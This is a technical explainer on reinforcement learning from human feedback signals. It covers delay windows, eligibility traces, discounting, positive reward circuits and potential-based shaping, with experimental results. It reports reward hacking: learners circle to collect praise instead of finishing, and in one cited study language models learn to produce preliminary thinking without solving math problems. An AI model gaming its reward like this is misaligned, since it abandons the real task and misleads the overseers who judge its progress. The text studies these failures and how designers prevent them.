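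Another eight people trained a version that used a gamma distribution with shape 2.0 and scale 0.28, which Knox and Stone had given as an example in 2009. This curve peaks within half a second and puts only about 1% of the credit on anything more than 2 seconds old, while the wide range puts more than half there. The gamma version did worse, and Warnell and colleagues think this was because the throws and spins that decided the score got too little credit. The groups were small and contained different people, but the trainers' observed delays make the explanation convincing.

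Deep TAMER also changed how the program learns from a signal shared between steps. Suppose two steps each get half the credit, the model predicts a reward of 2 for one and 0 for the other, and the trainer sends +1. TAMER changes nothing, because the average prediction is already 1. Deep TAMER moves each prediction towards the signal separately, lowering the first and raising the second. Warnell and colleagues thought this was closer to the idea that a signal is about an individual action. But if the trainer means only one of the two steps, TAMER's rule can eventually separate their predictions, whereas Deep TAMER's prediction for each step will still include some of the praise meant for its neighbours. Deep TAMER beat TAMER by a wide margin at bowling, but this doesn't show that its rule is better, because the version of TAMER tested used a linear model that was probably too simple for images.

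Some evidence suggests that the blurring matters when a learner changes its behaviour quickly. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) used Deep TAMER to train a character in the video game Minecraft to walk round the edge of a room. They shared each signal over the period from 0.2 to 2 seconds before it. Successive signals often covered some of the same moments, so praise or blame for a turn one way also went to a turn the other way, and the character got stuck alternating between left and right. Two of the researchers did the training, in three runs, so this illustrates what can go wrong but is not an estimate of how often it does.

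### A fixed lag and a fading trace

A designer can use a fixed lag instead of a delay distribution, so that each signal applies to what the learner did a set number of steps ago. In the corridor, a lag of one step would credit the praise to the forward step. But a trainer's delay varies, so designers usually combine the lag with an *eligibility trace*, a running record of recent behaviour in which older steps gradually count for less.

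MacGlashan and colleagues used this combination in real-time COACH, a program that reads a signal as an advantage. At every time step, the program updates its trace e:

e ← λe + g

Here g is the change to the policy that would make the action from d steps ago more likely, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the trace fades. When a signal arrives, the program changes the policy by the trace multiplied by the signal and a small step size. An action from d + n steps ago has a weight of λⁿ. TAMER's credits sum to 1, but the total of these weights approaches 1/(1 − λ), so a slower fade also gives each signal a larger effect.

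The program controlled a small wheeled robot, a TurtleBot, which chose an action every 33 milliseconds. The lag was six steps, or 0.198 seconds. For ordinary signals of +1 and −1, λ was 0.95, which halves the weight for about every 0.45 seconds further back. These settings put about 60% of the weight on the period from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds before the signal, when the trainer most likely saw the behaviour she is responding to.

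A separate button sent +4 and used a trace with λ = 0.9999, whose weight takes almost four minutes to halve. In a technique called lure training, the trainer first taught the robot to follow a pink ball, then used the ball to lead it to a cylinder and pressed the +4 button to reward the whole approach. The robot afterwards went to the cylinder without the ball. TAMER, which shared each signal among actions taken 0.2 to 0.8 seconds earlier, failed to learn from the lure, as MacGlashan and colleagues had expected.

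COACH learned five behaviours in less than two minutes each, but the trainer was one of the researchers and knew how the program worked. The slow trace would be risky with other trainers. An action still has about 70% of its weight in that trace after two minutes, so the +4 button rewarded nearly everything the robot had done in the session, including any mistakes.

Arumugam and colleagues adapted COACH to work with neural networks and called the result Deep COACH. They found that a lag of one step worked for their trainers, compared with six in the original, because a step in their Minecraft task lasted just over a second. A lag of six steps would have credited each reward to behaviour from more than six seconds earlier. A designer who copies a lag from another system should therefore convert it to seconds first. Arumugam and colleagues also slowed the game's clock to give trainers more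 time to react, which is often the simplest remedy where the task allows it.

Deep COACH stores a window of up to ten steps for each signal, starting after the previous signal so that the windows don't overlap. With λ = 0.35, the last step in a full window gets about 65% of the weight and the one before it about 23%. Arumugam and colleagues acknowledged that a window might still contain behaviour the trainer hadn't meant to judge. They relied on most signals being consistent, and kept the policy close to random so that a few more signals could reverse a mistake.

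Another weakness of an ordinary trace is that it always gives the most weight to the most recent moment it covers. In COACH this is 0.2 seconds before the signal, about the shortest delay a person can manage. *Learning From the Past with Cascading Eligibility Traces* (2025), a paper on how brains might learn from late information, identifies the same problem in models of synapses, where exponential fading mixes together everything that happened during the delay. The paper proposes a trace modelled on a chain of chemical reactions, which can keep precise timing over delays of seconds to minutes.

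Each stage in such a chain feeds the next, so the record of an event builds up, peaks some time later and then fades. If every stage fades at the same rate, the record has the shape of a gamma distribution. Two stages with a time constant of 0.28 seconds reproduce the curve that Knox and Stone gave as an example. A designer could therefore get the benefits of a delay distribution from a running record, without storing a history of recent steps. However, the 2025 work did not involve human trainers. A chain tuned to the wrong delay would also still credit the wrong behaviour.

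### Comparing window lengths

Designers can't easily tell how precisely they need to set the window, because testing each setting usually means finding more trainers. If the program stores the time of every key press, though, they can apply different windows to the same signals and train a new learner with each one.

*Feedback Manipulation Regularization* (Poole and Lee, 2026) trains a policy to imitate recorded demonstrations, some good and some flawed, and uses a person's feedback on the flawed ones to make the actions she marked as bad less likely. In a navigation task, a person watched replays and pressed keys when the simulated robot moved towards or away from the required route. The program applied each signal to the preceding 600 milliseconds.

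Poole and Lee also tried 300 and 1,000 milliseconds on one of the harder versions of the task, with 10 good demonstrations and 50 flawed ones. They trained five policies for each window, differing only in their random starting points, or seeds:

| Window | Success rate | Share of steps off the required route |
|---|---|---|
| 300 ms | 0.688 ± 0.46 | 0.124 ± 0.25 |
| 600 ms | 0.708 ± 0.45 | 0.097 ± 0.21 |
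| 1,000 ms | 0.758 ± 0.43 | 0.119 ± 0.30 |

The longest window had the highest success rate and the middle one kept closest to the route, but these differences are small compared with the spread. A yes-or-no outcome with a success rate of about 0.7 has a standard deviation of about 0.46 whatever the window, so the spread figures mostly reflect that some attempts succeed and others fail. They reveal little about how much the five policies differed from one another, which we would need to know to judge whether a gain of 0.07 was luck. The table gives no good reason to prefer one window, and suggests that the choice within this range mattered less here than in bowling, perhaps because someone watching a robot follow a route does not have to wait for pins to fall.

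### When every delay is different

All of these rules assume that the trainer's delays follow one pattern throughout training. That may not hold for people who supervise a machine that mostly works, because they can be distracted, or see a small mistake and wait to find out whether the machine recovers. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) studies this problem when the person takes over the controls instead of pressing a key.

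In one example, a robot veers off its path and the supervisor takes control just before it hits a tree. A program that only imitates the supervisor will learn to avoid a tree at the last moment, but it may not learn to stay on the path. To learn that, it has to identify which of the robot's earlier actions led to the takeover. But when Zhu and colleagues labelled every action in the 30 time steps before a takeover as bad, the resulting policy performed poorly, probably because many of those actions had been fine.

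Their method, Learning from Delayed Intervention, asks the supervisor roughly how late she was. She chooses one of four labels:

1. The machine had made a minor mistake.
2. It had made a serious mistake that would have caused a crash within ten steps, or had slowed down badly or missed a clear opportunity.
3. It was about to fail.
4. It had already crashed, or the takeover came too late to save it.

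The labels record how much error she tolerated before acting. A stretch of driving that ended in a takeover at level 3 must have contained more error than one she watched at level 2 without taking over. If she was at level 4 during the second stretch, the program can't tell which contained more error, because she might have tolerated a lot of it without taking over.

From such pairs, the program learns a cost for every action in every state. It adds up the costs in each stretch, C₁ and C₂, and takes the probability that the first was worse to be

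e^C₁ / (e^C₁ + e^C₂)

The program then adjusts the costs so that stretches that ended in takeovers have higher costs than those that didn't. Ordinary lane-keeping appears in both kinds of stretch, so raising its cost would not help to distinguish them. Drifting towards the verge appears mainly before takeovers, so its cost goes up. The program also adds random errors to the supervisor's actions and learns to assign each altered action a cost equal to the size of its error. Finally, it trains a policy that imitates the supervisor where she was in control and avoids high-cost actions everywhere else.

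Zhu and colleagues tested the method with human supervisors in three simulated driving tasks. They compared it with HG-DAgger, an established method that imitates what people do after taking over. On a busy four-lane highway, 34% of drives with the new method ended early in a crash or by leaving the road, compared with 85% with HG-DAgger. The average distance was 928 units, compared with 510. On a roundabout, 24% of drives ended early with the new method and 36% with HG-DAgger. At an intersection, the figures were closer, at 40% and 45%, and the cars completed the turn about as often with either method.

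The highway result somewhat overstates the value of the supervisor's labels, because the new method also learned from unsupervised drives. Without these, 50% of its drives ended early, still far fewer than with HG-DAgger. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the supervisor's own labels with the level of tolerance they had asked her to aim for, 58% ended early. When they left out the exercise with random errors, almost every drive failed, so the comparisons alone were not enough to locate the mistakes.

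They also measured the effect of delay directly, using a simulated humanoid robot and a program in place of the human supervisor. With the same amount of data in each case, HG-DAgger scored 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with average ones and 3,343 with long ones. The new method scored 3,863 on the data with long delays, recovering more than half of the drop from short to long delays. A method that used comparisons between stretches of behaviour did nearly as well, at 3,739.

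A takeover contains more information than a key press because it also demonstrates what to do, so the method may not work as well with two buttons. But asking people roughly how late they were should still work, since it takes the trainer little effort and can be done after the session.

### Signals that a backward window cannot place

A delay distribution can only assign a signal to something that has already happened. In Deep TAMER, for example, a step that begins after the signal gets a weight of zero. When the trainers in the kitchen praised an empty bowl to get the robot to pick it up, the action they wanted had not happened yet, so no window over past actions could have credited it. A wider window would only have spread the hint over more of the wrong actions. A separate channel for hints would avoid this problem.

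Judgements of a whole sequence cause a different problem. A trainer who praises a parking manoeuvre may mean all ten seconds of it, and a designer could choose a window long enough to cover them. But if her next signal is about one turn of the wheel, the same window would spread it over ten seconds of unrelated driving. COACH's second button avoids this by letting the trainer choose which trace to use, but the program can't infer her choice from the timing alone. Some sequences are also hard to divide up at all. In the Minecraft room, standing in a corner could be part of a good patrol or a sign that the character had stopped patrolling, depending on what it did before and afterwards.

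Finally, a trainer's attention varies over a session. As she gets tired, her delays may grow and she may miss things, so a distribution of delays measured in the first five minutes can be wrong by the twentieth. Designers can test how badly a program copes with this by using simulated trainers, because they know which behaviour each simulated reward was for. Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) built a simulated observer whose feedback was delayed, partly random and not sustained throughout training. They used it to test DQN-TAMER, a method that learns from both human feedback and programmed reward. Another approach is to try to keep the trainer interested. In *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, Li, Hung and colleagues investigated whether a learner's behaviour outside the task itself can get people to give more and better feedback.

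## Why adding up a trainer's rewards goes wrong

Even if the designer solves the timing problem, so that every signal goes to the step the trainer meant, an ordinary reinforcement learning program may never finish the task, because it adds up the signals it expects in the future.

Imagine a trainer in the corridor who judges perfectly. After each step, she sends the learner that step's action value for γ = 0.9, as worked out earlier: 1 for going forward from B, 0.9 for going forward from A and 0.81 for going back from B to A. A learner that always takes the step with the highest signal will walk straight to the goal. A learner that adds up the signals, also with γ = 0.9, gets 1 for entering the goal from B, which ends the episode. If it goes back and forth between the two cells forever, it gets

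0.81 + 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.9² × 0.81 + … ≈ 8.5

so it never enters the goal.

The trainer's 0.81 for the step back already includes the reward at the goal, discounted because the goal is now further away. The summing learner treats the 0.81 as a separate reward, then adds 0.9 for the next step, which includes the same goal reward again. This double counting is the main error in interpreting human reward.

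This trainer never punished anything. Real trainers usually punish a step in the wrong direction, which helps, but often not enough.

### When looping pays

Suppose the trainer gives +1 for each forward step and −0.5 for a step back, and the episode ends at the goal. From B, entering the goal earns 1. Going back and forth forever earns −0.5 for the step back and +1, discounted once, for the step forward. Each further round earns the same again, discounted by another γ²:

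(−0.5 + γ) × (1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = (γ − 0.5)/(1 − γ²)

| Discount factor γ | Entering the goal from B | Looping forever from B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.39 |
| 0.823 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.11 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 24.6 |
| 1 | 1 | no upper limit |

Looping has the higher return when (γ − 0.5)/(1 − γ²) > 1, which simplifies to γ² + γ > 1.5, or γ above about 0.823. With the same signals from the same trainer, the learner therefore learns the task at γ = 0.7 but fails to complete it at γ = 0.9.

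The figure of 0.823 applies only to this corridor and these rewards. If the trainer did not punish the step back at all, the threshold would fall to about 0.62. If she punished it with a full −1, the learner would never gain by looping. A trainer can prevent the problem by punishing the way back at least as much as she rewards the way forward. In the corridor she only has to do this for one step, but in a larger task she has to do it for every route that returns the learner to a place it has already been. Knox and Stone suspected that people would find this way of rewarding very unnatural, and the trainers in the garden-path experiments did leave loops that the learner could gain from.

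In the late 1990s, researchers studying bonus rewards written by programmers described positive circuits, which are loops of behavior whose rewards add up to more than zero. Knox and Stone connected these circuits with human reward, arguing that most tasks are likely to contain at least one because people tend to praise more than they punish. If reaching the goal ends the episode, it also ends the praise, so the learner gets more total reward by avoiding the goal.

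### Why a larger reward at the goal may not help

When γ is below 1, the trainer can fix this by making G, the reward for entering the goal, greater than the value of looping. A reward of 3 is enough at γ = 0.9, but she needs about 25 at γ = 0.99. If each key press is worth +1, she then has to press about 25 times for a single step, fast enough for the credit rule to assign all the presses to that step.

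At γ = 1, no goal reward is large enough to make entering the goal better than going round the loop again. Each round earns −0.5 + 1 = 0.5, and delaying the goal doesn't reduce its value. Entering the goal at once earns G, while going round n times first earns G + 0.5n. Raising G increases both totals by the same amount, so the difference is still 0.5n.

Designers conventionally use γ = 1 for episodic tasks with a goal. This is often safe with programmed reward, because the programmer can subtract 1 on every step so that any loop lowers the learner's total. A designer could do something similar with human reward by shifting the scale so that even the "good" key sends a negative number. Knox and Stone rejected this because it assumes that every way of ending the episode is a success. If the episode could also end in a crash, a learner that received negative reward on every step might do best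 by crashing quickly, and the trainer would no longer be able to decide which endings are good.

### Taking the highest-rated action

TAMER avoids the problem by not adding up rewards. In state s, it takes the action a with the highest R̂(s, a), where R̂ is its prediction of the trainer's reward. At B, it compares +1 with −0.5 and steps forward.

Adding the same amount to all of a trainer's rewards doesn't change what a myopic learner does. If she added 10 to every signal in the corridor, it would still choose forward over back, because forward would earn 11 and back 9.5. A summing learner, however, would now loop at any γ above about 0.12.

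When Knox and Stone introduced TAMER, they pointed out that its model only has to rank the actions in each state as the trainer would. It can be badly wrong about the size of her rewards and still produce the behaviour she wants. They also found that the learner often didn't need a separate exploration method. If she keeps punishing an action, its predicted reward eventually falls below that of some alternative, which the learner then tries. This doesn't work for good actions the trainer doesn't know about, so the designer has to add another form of exploration to find them.

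TAMER's rule in effect treats the trainer's signals like those of the perfect judge above. MacGlashan and colleagues write that one can interpret feedback to a myopic learner as examples of the action values under the best policy. The rule still fails if the trainer ranks the actions wrongly. A trainer who praised the step back from B more than the step forward would get a loop from a TAMER program too. But she could end it by rating the step forward higher, whereas with a summing learner at γ = 1 she would have to punish enough to outweigh all the praise in the loop.

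Designers had been moving in this direction without remarking on it. With programmed reward, γ is rarely below 0.9. Knox and Stone collected the values used in earlier systems that learned from human reward, writing to some of the researchers for unpublished figures. The kitchen robot used 0.75. Cobot, a software character in a text-based online community, used 0.7, and three other systems used 0.75 or 0.9. The apparent exception was a controller for a prosthetic arm with γ = 0.99, but a discount factor, like a credit window, has to be interpreted in seconds. The controller acted every 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for only about 13% as much as an immediate one. With steps of 0.8 seconds, the same γ would give that reward about 99% of its value.

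### One set of rewards, fifteen discount factors

Knox and Stone tested their explanation in two experiments, first published in 2012. The first used recordings from the 19 people who had used TAMER to train simulated cars to escape from a valley. Knox and Stone built a fixed model of the rewards each person would give, based on that person's third training session. A separate reinforcement learning program then learned from each model at 15 discount factors from 0 to 1. It had 4,000 attempts, each of which ended after 400 time steps if the car had not escaped. They measured its performance over the last 500 attempts.

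With γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible result, in which the car never escaped. With γ = 0.99, 18 of them led to the same result. Yet all 19 programs collected more predicted human reward per attempt at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. Knox and Stone watched five of the programs at γ = 1, and each car repeated roughly the same circuit until time ran out.

The rewards were fixed, so the trainers could not have behaved differently from one discount factor to the next, and the experiment isolates the effect of summing a given set of human rewards. Knox and Stone were confident about the results at the lowest and highest discount factors. At γ = 1, a policy that repeats a circuit with a positive total reward is among the best available, so a better learning program would not have solved the problem. At intermediate values, a different program might have collected more reward, so the exact shape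 of the decline is less certain.

The weakness is that all 19 people had trained a myopic program. A trainer who sees a learner respond to her last few signals may praise each good move more than she would if the learner planned ahead. The recordings can't show whether she would have adapted in time to prevent a circuit.

### Training live in a maze

In the second experiment, people trained the learner at the same discount factor that it used to choose its actions. The task was the maze mentioned earlier, a grid of 30 cells in which a simulated robot moved up, down, left or right about every 0.8 seconds. The shortest route to the goal took 19 steps. Knox and Stone recruited the trainers online, told them to teach the robot to find water as fast as possible, and let them choose how to use the reward and punishment keys. Training stopped when the robot had reached the goal five times or taken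 300 steps.

The learner predicted the trainer's rewards in the same way as TAMER but used a map of the maze to plan with them. It kept an estimate V of how much reward it could collect from each cell and repeatedly updated the estimates:

V(s) ← the highest value, over all actions a, of R̂(s, a) + γV(s′)

Here s′ is the cell that action a leads to. The program updated every cell about 40 times per step, so its plan was always close to the best one for the rewards it had learned. If it failed to reach the goal, the likely cause was the objective it was maximising rather than poor planning.

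After exclusions, mostly for technical errors or for giving almost no feedback, 42 trainers remained. Success fell as the discount factor γ rose. The table shows how many trainers' rewards contained a positive circuit at the end. Its p-values compare the number of robots that reached the goal all five times with the number at γ = 0.

| γ | Trainers | Difference from γ = 0 | Trainers with a positive circuit |
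|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | | 10 |
| 0.7 | 8 | p = 0.44 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 10 | p = 0.03 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 7 | not reported | 5 |
| 1 | 7 | p = 0.0006 | 5 |

Of the 42 trainers, 35 (83.3%) had a positive circuit. The 2014 article's preview of results gives 86.6%, which must be an error, since the full results section has the correct figure.

All ten trainers in the most successful group created positive circuits. Their learners looked only at the next reward, so the circuits did no harm. The seven trainers who created none had all punished heavily, giving less than 0.63 units of reward for each unit of punishment. Positive circuits are therefore a normal by-product of how people train, and they become a problem when the learner looks far enough ahead to exploit them.

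In each group, the robots that never reached the goal had also received more reward relative to punishment than any of those that did. As γ rose, training failed at lower ratios of reward to punishment, so a ratio that worked with a short-sighted learner could fail with a far-sighted one. It is hard to explain why the failing robots had higher ratios without something like positive circuits, since one might expect people to punish a robot that is wandering about.

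### How far the evidence reaches

Each group in the maze experiment had only seven people, so one person's result changed the group's success rate by 14 percentage points, and the comparison between γ = 0 and γ = 0.7 could easily have missed a real difference. The experiment gives good evidence against very high discount factors but does not show that γ must be zero. Knox and Stone later repeated the myopic condition with 20 new trainers and got a lower success rate, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29).

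All the live results also come from one maze with one route to learn, and Knox and Stone warned that different keys, instructions or learning programs might change the results. But reward-maximising learners failed in the same way in the garden-path experiments, which used another task, several other learning programs and far more people.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) provides more varied evidence from 90 small grid tasks and a simulated judge that compared pairs of short clips. The judge tended to prefer the clip whose actions were closer to optimal. A program used these choices to learn a number for every action in every state. One learner, like TAMER, took the action with the highest number, while another treated the numbers as rewards and added them up with γ = 1.

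The two learners performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs. Knox and colleagues had expected the result to depend on the most rewarding loop. If that loop's total reward was positive, they predicted the summing learner would go on forever, which is good only in a task that should never end. If the total was negative, the learner would end the task whether or not that was best. The prediction was correct in 73 of the 75 runs, and in the other two both learners did almost perfectly.

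The simulation supports the explanation, but adding up judgements often did no harm, since the learners performed equally well in the other 1,005 runs. In this experiment, the ideal number for the best action in every state was zero, so a learner that estimated the numbers well had little to gain from a loop, whereas human praise has no such upper limit.

Some systems have succeeded using human feedback as ordinary reward. MacGlashan and colleagues mention the prosthetic arm and the online character, although the character's users gave less feedback over time. Neither task ended at a goal, so neither learner could lose future praise by finishing. More recently, *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) describes an earlier system, GUIDE, that used people's live feedback directly as a reward for every moment and performed better in difficult visual tasks. These results count against a general rule that learners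 must never add up human rewards, but the problem remains in tasks where circling earns more than finishing. A designer who wants to use a high discount factor should check for this first.

### Reward climbs while the task stalls

A designer who watches only the total reward will think that training is going well. In the car experiment, the programs at γ = 1 often performed well at first but then deteriorated, usually quickly, until the car never escaped. The length of the good period varied between trainers, so a short trial could easily have ended before the decline began. Even as the driving got worse, the program was succeeding at its learning objective, because it had found a better way of collecting reward.

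The remedy is to measure progress on the task separately from reward, for instance by recording how often the learner reaches the goal and how long it takes. If reward rises while these measures do not improve, the learner has probably found a circuit with a positive total reward. In a small task with finitely many states, a designer can also search the learned reward model for such circuits, as Knox and Stone did.

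If the program has stored the trainer's signals, a second check is to train a new learner on them with γ = 0. If the new learner reaches the goal, the signals were good enough and the fault was in adding them up. If it still fails, the cause may be a timing error or an inconsistent trainer, and lowering the discount factor will not be enough.

The problem also occurs when another program does the judging. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained language models on scores for each step of a mathematical solution. When they added the scores up, training collapsed by its 25th step as the models learned to write preliminary thinking without solving the math problem.

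### What the myopic answer costs

A myopic learner makes more work for the trainer, because she can use her signals to teach it what to do in each state but not what the task is for. Knox and Stone say she has to micromanage the learner's behaviour.

In the maze, a programmer could specify the whole task by giving 0 for reaching the goal and −1 for every other step. A learner that looks ahead could then work out all 19 steps of the route. A trainer with a myopic learner has to make the right action look best in every cell on the route, either by rewarding it directly or by relying on the learner to generalise from similar cells. If she overlooks one junction, the learner may get stuck there, even if it has learned the rest of the route.

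The trainer may also have to repeat her work when the environment changes. Suppose someone blocks the passage from B to the goal and opens a new one from A. A learner that had a map and aimed for the goal could change its route. A myopic learner has only learned that moving forward is good at B, so it will keep walking into the barrier until the trainer teaches it otherwise. For the same reason, it can't discover a better route than the one she has in mind, except by accident.

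A myopic learner can also make the opposite mistake, treating immediate reward as a judgment that already accounts for later consequences. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) tested TAMER in a 100-cell grid with a simulated trainer who gave only the task's immediate reward at each step and left the learner to work out the consequences. TAMER did badly, while Q-learning, a standard program that adds up future rewards, did well. They noted, citing the garden-path experiments, that people don't typically give this kind of feedback. But the trainer described earlier, who praises only arrival at the goal, comes close.

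They also considered a trainer who sends 1 for every correct action and 0 for every incorrect one. In their analysis, adding up these signals is safe because the policy the trainer is teaching has the highest total. A learner that always acts correctly earns 1 + γ + γ² + …, and every mistake removes a term.

This argument depends on the series continuing forever, but in the corridor it stops at the goal. Entering the goal from B earns 1, while going back and forth earns γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + … = γ/(1 − γ²), which is more than 1 once γ exceeds about 0.62. The trainer's policy keeps the highest total at every γ below 1 only if the learner can keep earning reward after it reaches the goal.

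## Letting the learner look further ahead without loops

A learner that adds up praise has an incentive to avoid the goal, because the praise ends there. The designer can remove this incentive by treating the task as continuing, so that the learner returns to the start whenever it reaches the goal and keeps receiving praise.

Suppose the goal in the corridor leads back to A, and the trainer still gives +1 for each forward step and −0.5 for each step back. A learner that always goes forward earns 1 per step. A learner that goes back and forth between A and B alternately earns −0.5 and +1, an average of 0.25 per step. At γ = 0.9, going forward forever from B is worth 10, while looping is still worth only 2.11.

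The trainer no longer has to punish the step back. Both steps from B now lead to A, so the learner only has to compare their immediate rewards. It will go forward as long as she rates the step back below +1.

In a continuing task, adding the same amount c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ) to the return of every policy, so it doesn't change which policy is best. Extra reward given only in the wrong places can still change it. With γ close to 1, the learner looks for the circuit with the most reward per step, and it will skip the goal if some detour earns more per step than the route to the goal.

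### Training in a continuing maze

In *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013), Knox and Stone repeated their maze experiment with the goal leading back to the start. They again used VI-TAMER, a planning program that combines TAMER's model of the trainer with *value iteration*, which repeatedly updates a value V for each cell.

VI-TAMER updates its model and its plan while the robot moves, and at each step it chooses the move with the highest R̂(s, a) + γV(s′). In the continuing version, the robot goes back to the start cell after reaching the goal, so the value of entering the goal includes the predicted reward from the next trip.

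After exclusions, 20 to 23 trainers remained at each of the five discount factors. At γ = 0.99, 19 of 23 got the robot to the goal five times within 300 steps, compared with 14 of 20 at γ = 0.9 and 12 of 23 at γ = 1. Success was similar at every discount factor below 1. Only the difference between 0.99 and 1 came close to statistical significance (p = 0.057). The weaker result at γ = 1 is unsurprising, because in a task that never ends, every policy with a positive average reward earns an infinite total reward.

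With groups of this size, a fairly large difference could go undetected, but there was no sign of the steep decline seen in the episodic maze. In that maze, the robots that failed had received the most reward relative to punishment, whereas in the continuing maze, at γ = 0.9 and below, the more successful robots had received the most. Knox and Stone knew of no earlier case in which people had consistently trained a far-sighted learner with live reward.

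### Learning the goal as well as the route

Success was similar at every γ below 1, so the argument for a high discount factor has to depend on what else the robots learned. Knox and Stone tested the successfully trained robots in two new situations without a trainer. In one, the robots started from each of ten cells off the shortest route. Of the 19 robots trained at γ = 0.99, 18 reached the goal from all ten cells in fewer than 100 steps each time. Robots trained at lower discount factors did so less often.

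In the other test, an obstacle blocked a cell on the route, two cells below the goal. Knox and Stone set the predicted reward for moving into that cell to zero, since the robot could not know how the trainer would judge the attempt. At γ = 0.99, nine of 19 robots found another way to the goal. One of 14 did so at γ = 0.9 and one of 12 at γ = 1, but none did below γ = 0.9.

A robot that had learned only which way to turn in each cell of the route would have had little to guide it in an unfamiliar cell and nothing to lead it round the obstacle. The results therefore suggest that the far-sighted robots had learned something about the goal itself. However, Knox and Stone pointed out that robots with different discount factors may have wandered through different parts of the maze during training, so the far-sighted ones may have had more experience of the cells in the first test.

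A robot could also pass that test without attaching any particular value to the goal. With a map and a high discount factor, it could plan its way back to the praised route and then follow it. The obstacle is a better test, because following the route no longer works. Even then, the robot may head for the goal mainly because the goal leads back to a stretch of praised steps. That is enough to get the robot to the goal, but the difference would matter to a trainer who wanted the robot to stay there.

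Trainers may also give little information about the goal. A trainer who rewards every move she would have made herself, and punishes all others, conveys only a route to it. Knox and Stone noted that some participants described training roughly this way.

### When the learner cannot update every state

VI-TAMER could keep the value of every cell up to date because the maze was small. Larger tasks have too many states for this, and many reinforcement learning programs mainly update states near the learner's current one. To see what difference this makes, Knox and Stone built a version that planned by simulating 40-step trips from the robot's current position. They compared it with VI-TAMER in the continuing maze at γ = 0.99, with about 20 trainers for each.

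With the new version, the robot took an average of 272 steps to reach the goal for the first time, compared with 93 with VI-TAMER. The medians were 250 and 70, so a few very slow robots don't explain the difference. The new version also made far fewer updates per step, but Knox and Stone doubted that this mattered much, because four times as many updates would have extended its exhaustive search by less than one step.

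They suspected a combination of generous praise and a starting value of zero for every cell. For example, if the trainer has praised the first five steps along a corridor of 50 cells, those cells have positive values while most of the cells ahead are still at zero, so the program rates turning back above going on. As long as the robot stays near the start, the trainer can't give feedback about the rest of the corridor, and the program's estimates there don't change. Maps of the learned values fitted this explanation, since many distant cells still had their starting value.

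A common way to make a learner explore is to start with high values everywhere. With a human trainer, this could make the robot try many moves she has already discouraged, which would tire her and make the robot seem unable to learn. Knox and Stone thought a milder version might work, such as starting the predicted rewards at an estimate of the average reward, but they did not test it.

With local updates, making the task continuing did not clearly improve overall performance, but it may have made success more stable. Four of the 11 robots that completed a perfect run early on in the continuing maze later relapsed, compared with seven of nine in the episodic maze (p = 0.09).

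Knox and Stone also made the car task continuing and reused the 19 recorded reward models. At a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, the car took about 153 fewer steps per attempt than in the episodic version, but it still performed especially badly at discount factors above 0.9. The best average result, at γ = 0.7, was only about eight steps better than a myopic learner's, and the difference could easily have been due to chance.

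### A maze with a pit

In the original episodic maze, a trainer could get the robot to the goal by punishing everything, because only the goal ended an episode. Knox and Stone removed this option by adding a black pit that was closer to the start than the goal was. Entering the pit also ended the episode in the episodic version, while in the continuing version both the pit and the goal led back to the start.

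They randomly assigned trainers to the episodic or continuing version and to VI-TAMER or the program with local updates, leaving 14 to 16 people in each group. All the robots used γ = 0.99. VI-TAMER in the continuing maze did best on every measure and reached the goal ten times far more often than in the episodic maze (p < 0.0001). This is stronger evidence for the continuing version than comparing the two earlier maze experiments, which used different people at different times. VI-TAMER's advantage over local updates in the continuing maze was less certain (p = 0.26 for reaching the goal ten times).

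In the episodic maze, the program with local updates did better than VI-TAMER (p = 0.04), probably because it was worse at finding loops that earned reward. A weak planner can therefore hide the effects of a badly chosen learning objective, and improving the planner may make the robot's behaviour worse. In 2014, Knox and Stone recommended far-sighted learning in continuing tasks for research, but myopic learning for practical applications because the problem with local updates was unsolved.

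### Rewards that cancel round a loop

Another approach is to change the rewards so that no loop gives the learner a net gain. Researchers first developed this approach for programmed bonus rewards. Bahrpeyma recounts a 1998 case in which a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle received a bonus for making progress towards a goal. It learned to ride in circles, collecting the bonus repeatedly.

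Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such failures to the form of the bonus. In *potential-based shaping*, the designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds a bonus to the programmed reward for moving from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The learner gains when it moves to a state with a higher potential and pays when it moves back. Consider a loop of n steps that starts and ends at s₀. The discounted bonuses add up to

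(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = γⁿΦ(s₀) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. At γ = 1, the sum is zero. Below 1, looping forever gives a total of −Φ(s₀). Going to a goal with a potential of zero gives the same total, so the bonuses give the learner no reason to prefer one to the other.

In the corridor with its original programmed reward and γ = 0.9, suppose the designer sets the potentials at 0.9 for A, 1 for B and 0 for the goal:

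| Step | Programmed reward | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 | 0 |
| B to A | 0 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19 | −0.19 |
| B to goal | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |

These potentials are the true values of the cells, and the totals equal the advantages of the steps. The learner can now find the best step by looking only at each step's immediate reward. With less accurate potentials, it would have to look further ahead, but the best policy would not change.

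In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng and colleagues proved this in general for a fixed potential under standard conditions. They also proved the converse, that any other added reward may lead to a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the task.

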